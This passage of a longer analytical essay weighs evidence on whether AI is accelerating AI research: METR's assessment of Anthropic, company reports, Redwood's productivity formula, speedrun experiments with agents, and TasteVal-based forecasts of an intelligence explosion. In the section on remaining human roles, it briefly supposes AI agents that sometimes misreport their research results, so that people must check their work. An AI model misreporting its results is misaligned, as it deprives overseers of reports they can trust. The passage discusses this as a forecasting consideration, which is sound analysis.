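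METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. The 80% is a judgment, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

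### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Publishing everything might not have settled whether AI research is already speeding up, because METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

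The redactions are especially unhelpful for the argument over taste. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That favours the rapid view, but readers can't see which bottlenecks METR examined or how it ruled them out, so they have to trust its judgment. One reason to trust it is that, by Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

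METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon. METR published no separate figures for individual stages of training, so it's unclear from its estimate how much of the speed-up came from better judgment and how much from faster implementation.

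One interview suggests that AI is speeding up research by making experiments quicker to implement. A researcher said that some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of coding, and that with AI's help people now test many more of their ideas. In this account, people still choose the ideas, but they need less taste because they can quickly test ideas they have doubts about, provided the experiment doesn't need many chips.

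Anthropic's public risk report in August had described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The error bars are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, or from 1.6.

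### What the companies report about themselves

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, who extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

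Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), assuming everything else stayed the same. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead. The trend may also slow if Claude has taken over the easiest quarter first and the rest requires more taste.

OpenAI measures activity in its research organisation. Until June 2026, its AI agents worked fewer hours in total than the people there. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. Researchers who ran experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, although the company also had more chips by then.

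In November, OpenAI reported that agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures.

In August, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models, and the chips assigned to one kind of training on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, which suggests that a shortage of chips limited OpenAI more than a shortage of ideas. It is less clear whether the replacement experiments were as valuable.

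Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 is the best evidence from a company for the constraint view. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind's internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

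A few weeks later, one of DeepMind's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. Things may have changed in those weeks, or he may have been speaking loosely, and leaders of AI companies have reasons to sound optimistic. But both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be keeping progress from slowing down without making the index rise any faster than before.

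### Why researchers feel faster than research is

The speed-up looks far greater than METR found if it is measured by code output. In June 2026 Anthropic said its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. According to Infobae's account of a company filing, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter, though nobody at Anthropic claims that its models are improving 45 times as fast.

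Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents have more than doubled the average Anthropic researcher's output, provided each line is as good and as concise as before. For example, if output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code exactly doubles output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. AI may well write longer code than people do, or write code for projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

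Surveys have a different problem, which is that people may not agree on what they are estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the survey from April 2026 in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. It distinguishes several things they could have meant:

- Without AI, the same week's work would have taken four times as long.
- AI does three-quarters of the work.
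- AI is as useful as having four times as many equally good colleagues.
- AI is as useful as having everyone at the company think, write, talk and code four times as fast.

The last of these, which Redwood calls serial labour acceleration, is worth the most. Four people can't finish one person's project in a quarter of the time, because they have to divide it up and wait for one another.

Suppose a researcher used to run one important experiment a week. With AI, the experiment takes a day, and the researcher spends the other four days making extra charts and trying side projects. That week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a fourfold gain. But if the extra work has little value, working 1.5 times as fast without AI might be just as useful.

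Even a genuine fourfold acceleration of everyone's work would not make AI progress four times as fast, because research also needs chips. Redwood's rough formula for the pace of progress, with the supply of chips unchanged, is

pace = ⅔ × (labour acceleration)^0.55 + ⅓

The power of 0.55 reflects how limited compute for experiments reduces the gains from faster labour. In this formula, better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress, and the remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. A labour acceleration of 4 makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast and AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood is unsure of the power and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress about 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast, respectively.

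Estimates of how much labour acceleration it would take to double the pace of AI progress therefore vary widely:

| Source | Labour acceleration needed |
|---|---|
| Redwood | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood understands it | About 8 |
| Cotra | About 10 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40, ten times what its survey found |

The third estimate is from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from a similar calculation and gets a figure between 4 and 9. She then raises it to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace.

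Cotra notes that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October. In informal Slack polls, their average answer was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. Under Redwood's formula, a labour acceleration of 12 would make AI progress about three times as fast, the top of the range METR considers believable. If METR's central estimate is right, either the staff overestimated how much faster they worked or the formula overestimates how much that speeds up AI progress.

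In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In METR's own survey (2026), the median respondent said AI had made them 3 times as fast, but the median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, so they believed it was growing.

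The sceptics may have made mistakes too. Redwood's best guess in spring was a labour acceleration of about 1.55, which converts to a pace of only about 1.2 under its formula. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. METR's estimate is well above that, though a figure near the bottom of its range would mean Greenblatt was right.

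### What outsiders can measure

The NanoGPT speedrun, where the Muon method first appeared, is a contest with public records to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By spring 2026, contestants had made training about 31 times as fast. METR (2026) classified each record by how deep an idea it needed, and attributed roughly 21-fold of the improvement to shallow and moderately deep changes. This is a good sign for how much AI agents could contribute, because they are better at finding such changes than deeper ones.

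METR (2026) proposed measuring how good the agents are by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. Because agents' cheap early gains soon run out, an agent makes more progress than a person below that budget and less above it.

METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to beat a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds in a contest to speed up training. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, vanished when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. By comparison, people had put an estimated $250,000 of labour into the contest.

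The horizons depend heavily on METR's estimate that a 1% gain costs $2,500 of human labour. If the cost is $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The improvement was small in every case, and its size doesn't depend on that estimate.

The agents also chose unambitious experiments. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of its solution, most of them different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. The maintainer's favorite idea came from GPT-5.5, which timed the steps of its training runs, noticed that loading the data was slow and rewrote that part.

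Taste was already the main constraint for the people in the contest. Two of the most successful contestants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Once they had a good idea, carrying it out was usually quick, in one case taking ten minutes. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. A large AI company tests its ideas on far bigger models, so it is more likely to run short of chips.

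Newer models have done much better. Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of that gap and Opus 5 closed 54%. Fable 5 closed 82%, reaching 2,726 steps after nearly nine days. It had closed only about 41% after the first day, so it kept finding improvements for much longer than the agents METR tested seemed to.

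The two experiments had different rules and starting points, so their results aren't directly comparable. Matching most of a known record is also easier than beating it, especially if a model has read about the winning methods. METR found this kind of contamination when it started agents from an older record. Even so, the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggests that conclusions about agents' limits can go out of date within months.

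If AI had greatly accelerated research in general, the effect might also show up in public discoveries. In August 2026, METR (2026) looked for changes in the rate of discovery in several fields, using January 2026 as a likely turning point. According to Human Progress, which quotes METR's conclusions, the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat, but improvements to algorithms had not accelerated dramatically. Algorithms are the closest of the three to AI research. But AI companies keep many of their algorithmic discoveries secret, and METR was writing before AI solved several famous mathematical problems that autumn.

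Epoch AI similarly found that progress had accelerated on three benchmark measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It did not find acceleration on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, though there was too little earlier data to be sure. METR's estimate for Anthropic also covers only well-specified tasks. A company could therefore be making much faster progress on checkable problems without its models' research taste improving nearly as fast.

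Totals for the whole industry can give a false impression of acceleration. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined revenue grew faster, even if neither company's own growth rate increased.

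### The same speed-up on either view

A twofold speed-up is what supporters of the rapid view would expect to see shortly before an explosion. Supporters of the constraint view would expect to see it shortly before progress levelled off. Redwood's formula shows why, if one combines it with Amdahl's law and supposes that AI does everything instantly except for a share of the work that needs human judgment:

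| Share of the work still at human speed | Maximum labour acceleration | Maximum pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 20 | 3.8 |

If judgment takes up 15% of the work and AI can't help with it, a company that now progresses twice as fast as before is already close to its maximum speedup of 2.2 times. If AI's taste is improving, the human share will keep shrinking and the same company will soon pass 3 times. Benchmark scores so far would look the same in both cases.

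METR's estimate is some evidence against the constraint view. In the 100-day project with 30 days of judgment, this formula limits AI's speed-up to a factor of at most 1.6, which is less than the 1.8 that METR's figures imply for AI alone. To reach 1.8, no more than about 24% of the work could still be done at human speed. Either judgment takes up less of the work than that, or AI is already helping with it, or the true speed-up is smaller. A factor of 1.4, as in METR's estimate for all developers, would easily fit the constraint view.

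How long the speed-up lasts is also informative, because the effect of a single boost to research wears off as ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI had doubled research effort once, in October 2025, and then stopped getting more useful. If research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, algorithms would have improved twice as fast at first, about 1.4 times as fast after six months and about 1.2 times as fast after a year.

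If Anthropic's progress stayed at about twice the old pace for a whole year, AI's contribution was probably growing throughout. Cotra warns that naively extrapolating this kind of growth implies superintelligence within a year. But most of the growth could have come from faster implementation rather than better taste, because coding agents improved greatly over the same period and researchers were still learning to use them.

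A ratio for the whole year also can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the year, or whether each new model was adding enough to research effort to pass the threshold of roughly 15% per ECI point. On the constraint view, the boost will fade once agents have little implementation left to take over, and on these figures most of it could be gone within a year. On the rapid view, AI will by then be choosing better experiments than researchers do, and the pace will keep rising.

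## What a critic would have to show to slow the forecast

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves as its general capabilities grow. Forecasters used to guess this rate, but TasteVal now offers a measurement. A critic could slow the forecast by showing that the measured rate won't last, that it doesn't apply to real research, or that better taste matters less than forecasters assume.

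### How far the forecast moves with taste

Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurement into the AI Futures Model. With Kokotajlo's parameters of August 2026, AI's taste doubles about once for every 8 points that AI gains on the ECI, the index of general capability. On TasteVal it has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. Changing only this number has a large effect on 10,000 simulations:

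| | Taste doubles every 8 points | Taste doubles every 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The 38% from December 2025 came from Lifland's parameters, so the rise from 38% to 51% partly reflects a difference between two forecasters. The median date moves by only about a year and a half because coding has to be automated in either case, and a company that keeps buying chips can reach superintelligence even if its doublings don't get shorter.

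Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that taste keeps doubling every 4.6 points for as long as the forecast runs. They also assume that the parts of taste they didn't test, including problem selection, improve just as fast, and that taste grows at the same rate in frontier research as on one chip. Everything else comes from Kokotajlo's estimates, which leave out deliberate slowdowns, so a critic can't slow this forecast by predicting regulation or a pause.

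Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) by the number of ECI points per doubling gives the growth rate per point. A result of 0.151 means that taste grows by roughly 15% with each point.

The last column below gives a rough estimate of how long each doubling of research speed would take, compared with the one before, if only taste improved. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Let *β* be the number of times research effort must double, after each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, to keep the algorithms improving at the same rate. Each doubling of research speed then takes 2^(*β*/*m* − 1) times as long as the one before. The estimate uses *β* from the model's median case of December 2025 and starts from Kokotajlo's taste parameters.

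| Rate of improvement | ECI points per doubling of taste | Growth per point | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal since December 2025 | 4.6 | 0.151 | 0.7 |
| Kokotajlo's parameters | 8 | 0.087 | 0.9 |
| TasteVal before December 2025 | 15.7 | 0.044 | 1.5 |

The break-even rate is about one doubling every 10 points according to the formula, but it appears to be nearer one every 8 in the simulations, which split almost evenly at that rate. To rule out a taste-only singularity in the typical simulation, a critic would have to show that taste doubles less often than once every 8 to 10 points. The 95% interval for TasteVal's recent rate is one doubling every 3.1 to 8.8 points, so only its slow end is close to that threshold.

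### Taste in the economists' condition

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%, and estimated the actual increase at about 9%. In their model, more capable AI helps only by getting more research out of each chip that runs AI researchers. They left research taste for later work.

Jaffe and Sherburn add that better taste also gets more out of each chip that runs experiments. If AI directs all the experiments, acceleration sustains itself when

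(0.151 × experiments' share of research spending) + (*γ* × AI researchers' share) > 0.154

Here *γ* is the gain in an AI researcher's output from one more ECI point, and Cunningham and colleagues put this gain between 0.15 and 0.3. The formula uses spending shares because a company that spends sensibly puts more money into whatever helps its research most, so an input's share of the budget indicates how strongly research responds to it.

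If the company spends nothing on human researchers, the loop sustains itself whenever *γ* exceeds about 0.21, for almost any split of its budget between experiments and AI researchers. With an equal split, a *γ* of 0.157 would be enough.

The result is much weaker if a third of the spending still goes to people. In that case, *γ* must be in the upper half of its range, and even the highest value isn't enough once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The next table shows the left-hand side of the condition when *γ* is 0.225, the middle of its range, and the rest of the budget is divided equally between experiments and AI researchers. Only two of the six combinations exceed 0.154, one of them barely.

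| ECI points per doubling of taste | Nothing spent on people | A third spent on people |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.104 |
| 15.7 | 0.135 | 0.090 |

The calculation also assumes that *γ* doesn't already include any of the benefit of better taste. If a more capable AI researcher achieves more partly because it chooses better experiments, the formula counts the same gain twice.

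### Five claims that would slow the forecast

If AI's taste is lower than it looks, an explosion would usually just come later, because regular doublings soon make up the difference. There might be no explosion at all if taste improves more slowly than forecast, or if the improvement stops mattering. Even then, AI could become extremely powerful through more chips and more automation, as in Kwa's model, but progress would not keep accelerating by itself.

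| Claim | Observation that would establish it | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The recent growth in taste is temporary | Over several new models, taste doubles less than once every 10 ECI points | Prevents a taste-only singularity in the typical simulation |
| Problem selection improves much more slowly than experimental taste | AI gets no better at choosing problems over several generations, while its TasteVal scores keep rising | Delays an explosion if people can choose the problems; prevents one if their choices hold up the rest |
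| Small-scale taste doesn't transfer to frontier research | AI's advantage over experts grows more slowly on larger experiments | Delays an explosion if AI only starts further behind; prevents one if its taste grows too slowly |
| People remain a large share of research effort | People's share of research spending stays above about a fifth | Prevents self-sustaining acceleration until the share falls |
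| Better taste brings sharply diminishing gains | AI's compute multiplier shrinks towards 1 as results get harder to reach | Ends an explosion early, or prevents it if the gains run out near the human level |

The figure of one fifth comes from the economists' condition, using TasteVal's recent rate, a *γ* of 0.225 and the rest of the budget split equally.

### A temporary burst

TasteVal's fast trend covers less than a year and only about three doublings, from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5. The forecast of superintelligence in late 2028 needs the trend to continue for another two years. The AI Futures Project itself suggests guessing that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, in which case this one would end in the second half of 2027.

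Kokotajlo has described one way a burst of progress could end. Around 2024, companies began rapidly increasing the computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, but they can't keep up that pace once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute. If its share rises from 5% to 50%, for example, the share can only double once more, and after that spending on reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total training compute. Kokotajlo was explaining faster progress on coding and other benchmarks, but the same limit could apply to research taste. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Halstead also mentions a rumoured backlog of improvements in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) that might have made progress in 2026 unusually fast.

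New models will test this soon. Suppose one scores 10 ECI points above Opus 5.5, which would take eight months at the 15 points a year the forecasters assumed in August. Its compute multiplier should be about 10 if taste still doubles every 4.6 points, about 5.5 at Kokotajlo's rate, and about 3.6 if taste has returned to its old rate. One model couldn't distinguish these rates, since the interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, but a series of models matching the old rate would be strong evidence that the burst was over.

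Counting in ECI points, which measure general capability, matters because if all AI progress sped up, taste would double in fewer months even if it improved no faster than everything else. Jaffe and Sherburn also found a change in the rate on TasteVal when they measured it against the ECI. Since December 2025, taste has improved more with each ECI point than it did before.

Supporters of the rapid view can reply that the change looks robust. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with many variations in method, and in every variation but one, at least 91% of their resampled datasets showed a break in the trend. The exception, which left out the two newest models, still showed a break in 82%. When Kokotajlo made his argument about reinforcement learning in December 2025, he thought progress was more likely than not to slow within a year or two, but it has sped up since then. The rate would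 also have to fall a long way, because even if it halved, taste would double every 9.2 points, which is still close to break-even.

### A lag in choosing problems

TasteVal's result applies to research taste as a whole only if models' skill at choosing problems keeps up, and current evidence suggests that it lags. The best models now beat the expert baseline on TasteVal, but even the best model that Baig, Joren and Benton tested agreed with experts about safety proposals less often than other researchers did.

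How much this would slow the forecast depends on how the two parts of taste combine. Suppose they contribute equally, so that overall taste grows at the average of their two rates. If problem selection didn't improve, overall taste would double every 9.2 ECI points, which is near break-even. If problem selection improved at the slow rate that TasteVal measured for experimental taste before December 2025, overall taste would double about every 7 points, and the typical simulation would still accelerate. A critic therefore needs to show that problem selection barely improves, or that it matters more than designing experiments.

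The parts of research taste might also combine so that a failure in one cancels out strength in another. If a company's AI chose worthless questions, the company would get no benefit from the AI's excellent experimental taste, because even perfectly designed experiments on those questions would produce nothing useful.

The best reply is that people can choose the research questions for a while. An AI company already knows many of the questions it wants answered, such as how to train an equally good model on fewer chips, and a few good researchers might set enough questions to occupy thousands of agents. AI's lag in research taste would then delay full automation but slow research only slightly until the agents ran out of good questions.

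The researchers Baig and colleagues recruited barely agreed about the proposals until they had discussed them. A critic would therefore need a better test, preferably one that runs the proposed projects and compares their results.

Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder with engineering at the bottom, then experiments, then ideas, and strategy at the top. They warn that there may be little data about the top of the ladder until shortly before full automation. So AI's poor record at choosing problems is weak evidence that full automation is far away. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next.

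### From one chip to thousands

AI might have excellent taste in experiments that take an hour but mediocre taste in those that take a month. A company could check by repeating a TasteVal task with 8 chips, then 64, then 512, and comparing AI with the company's best researchers each time.

If AI's research taste started lower in larger experiments but grew at the same rate, the delay would be short. For example, if its taste in frontier research were a quarter of its measured taste, it would need two extra doublings to catch up. That is 9.2 ECI points, or about seven months at 15 points a year. The forecast would change much more if taste grew more slowly in large experiments, because its growth might then fall below the break-even rate.

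There is some evidence that small experiments miss important improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for pretraining by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 a year in frontier models. Some of the most valuable improvements may therefore hardly show up in a small model.

This dependence on scale could also limit what good taste achieves. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues describe a world in which

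capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 achieves nothing until the company gets more chips. In such a world even perfect taste could not cause an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

The economists also offer a less discouraging explanation of Gundlach's result. Companies were building larger and larger models during those years, so researchers looked for methods that work at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they could look for methods that work at the scale they had. The Muon method was discovered on a very small model and also helps much larger ones, though one success can't show how often that happens.

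### The people who remain

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. If they also took 90% of the budget left after salaries, they would take about 60% of the whole budget, twice the level at which even the most favourable *γ* stops being enough.

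In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started below 1%. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research budgets AI researchers now take up.

One reason people could keep a large share of the work is that automating old tasks may reveal new ones, a possibility that Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie. Progress could still be fast, but each advance would require a human contribution that AI couldn't yet make. An early sign would be a company dismissing junior engineers while hiring more research scientists.

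The other reason is trust. Halstead thinks "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether an AI reasons soundly and does what its users intend, could plausibly be the bottleneck even for automating coding. A company whose agents had excellent taste but sometimes misreported their results would still have to pay people to check their work.

However, a company may spend more on people than it needs to. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it may keep employing them to do work that AI could do, because organisations change slowly or regulations require it. The threshold may also be too high, since the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress would lower it from 0.154 to about 0.07. At that lower threshold, with TasteVal's recent rate, a *γ* of 0.225 and the rest of the budget divided equally, people could take up about three-fifths of spending without stopping the acceleration.

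### When better taste stops helping

The slow growth of TasteVal's final scores is the best evidence for diminishing gains. The scores have doubled only about once every 18 ECI points, or about every 14 months at 15 ECI points a year. If final scores were the right measure of taste, the typical simulation would be far below break-even.

Supporters of the rapid view can reply that the AI Futures Model already allows for research getting harder, which is part of what slows the final scores. A critic therefore has to show that good taste loses its advantage over poor taste as problems get harder, not just that all researchers slow down.

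A critic could test this by giving AI and experts 400 hours of computing time instead of 40. If AI reached the experts' 40-hour result in half the time but needed almost as long as they did to reach their 400-hour result, its better taste would mainly help it find the easy improvements sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear evidence that more time would let the experts overtake the models. When Opus 5.0 was made to think longer between experiments, its final results were 29% better than the experts', although on only six tasks.

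If the gains do run out, it matters where. If taste stops helping once it is ten times as good as the expert baseline, Opus 5.5 is only about two doublings from the limit, and an explosion driven by taste would end almost as soon as it began. If the limit is a thousand times the baseline, nearly nine doublings remain, which is enough for most of what the rapid view predicts.

### What supporters of the rapid view have to show

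The forecasters accept that their forecast needs research taste to improve well beyond the human level. *TastyBench* quotes AI 2027 as saying that, without better selection of experiments, research would "hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks". So if taste stalls, supporters of a rapid forecast can't rely on faster coding or more agents instead.

So far, proponents of the forecast have evidence of roughly one doubling above the expert baseline, on small problems with a visible score. They still need to show that AI can stay ahead of experts when it has to choose its own measure of success, when each experiment is expensive, and when nobody has picked the problem for it. The most convincing demonstration would be for a company to let AI choose a substantial part of its large experiments for several months and get better models from them than from the experiments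 its researchers chose.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues should also say in advance what would change their minds. In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed several things he would watch. One was revenue growth in 2026: fourfold or more would move his dates earlier, and twofold or less would move them later. But nearly everything on the list concerned when AI would automate coding. He expected little evidence to appear within a year about how fast progress would be after that, and he thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more than the parameter values. TasteVal has since supplied some of that evidence, so he and his colleagues could now name a doubling rate that would make them expect a slower explosion.

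### What companies could publish

AI companies already have much of the information that would test these claims. The suggestions below come from Cunningham and colleagues and Toner and colleagues:

| Data | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments that AI designed, compared with those people designed | Whether research managers trust AI's taste |
| Spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers over time | Whether people remain a large share of research effort |
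| Gains in algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes | Whether improvements found in small models carry over |
| Share of technical advances for which AI would deserve to be first author | Whether AI contributes important ideas |
| Computing power used to train each model since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving, and how much research that takes |

The comparison between AI-designed and human-designed experiments may be the most revealing. Chips are scarce and expensive, so a company would be unlikely to use most of them to test AI's ideas unless those ideas worked. The figure would need some interpretation because AI could design thousands of tiny experiments while people controlled the few large ones.

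Companies could also experiment on themselves, ideally, according to the economists, by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. A much cheaper substitute would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If managers said that doubling the researchers would add 10% to progress and doubling the chips 60%, the company would be short of chips, and better taste would be worth more to it than extra agents.

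Companies have reasons to keep this information to themselves. It could help competitors, it takes effort to collect, and investors may prefer a more selective account. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could give detailed figures to governments in private and publish more general ones. They also warn that a strict legal duty to disclose could make companies more guarded about what they now share informally.

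### Why new data may not settle the matter

The main warning from the CSET workshop is that better data might not change either side's mind. Toner and colleagues found that each view contains assumptions that let its supporters explain away contrary evidence. For instance, when models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could conclude that the models lacked general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up.

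As AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion see a process that will speed up the automation of the rest. Critics may answer that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so fast progress on them only means that AI reaches the next obstacle sooner.

People would probably dispute TasteVal's results in the same way. If new models fell below the fast trend, supporters of the rapid view could say that companies had not yet trained their models specifically for taste. If the models stayed on the trend, supporters of the constraint view could say that the tasks were still too small and too easy to score. Either reply could be correct. Toner and colleagues point out that when nobody has yet run into a bottleneck, it is hard to tell whether there isn't one or AI hasn't reached it.
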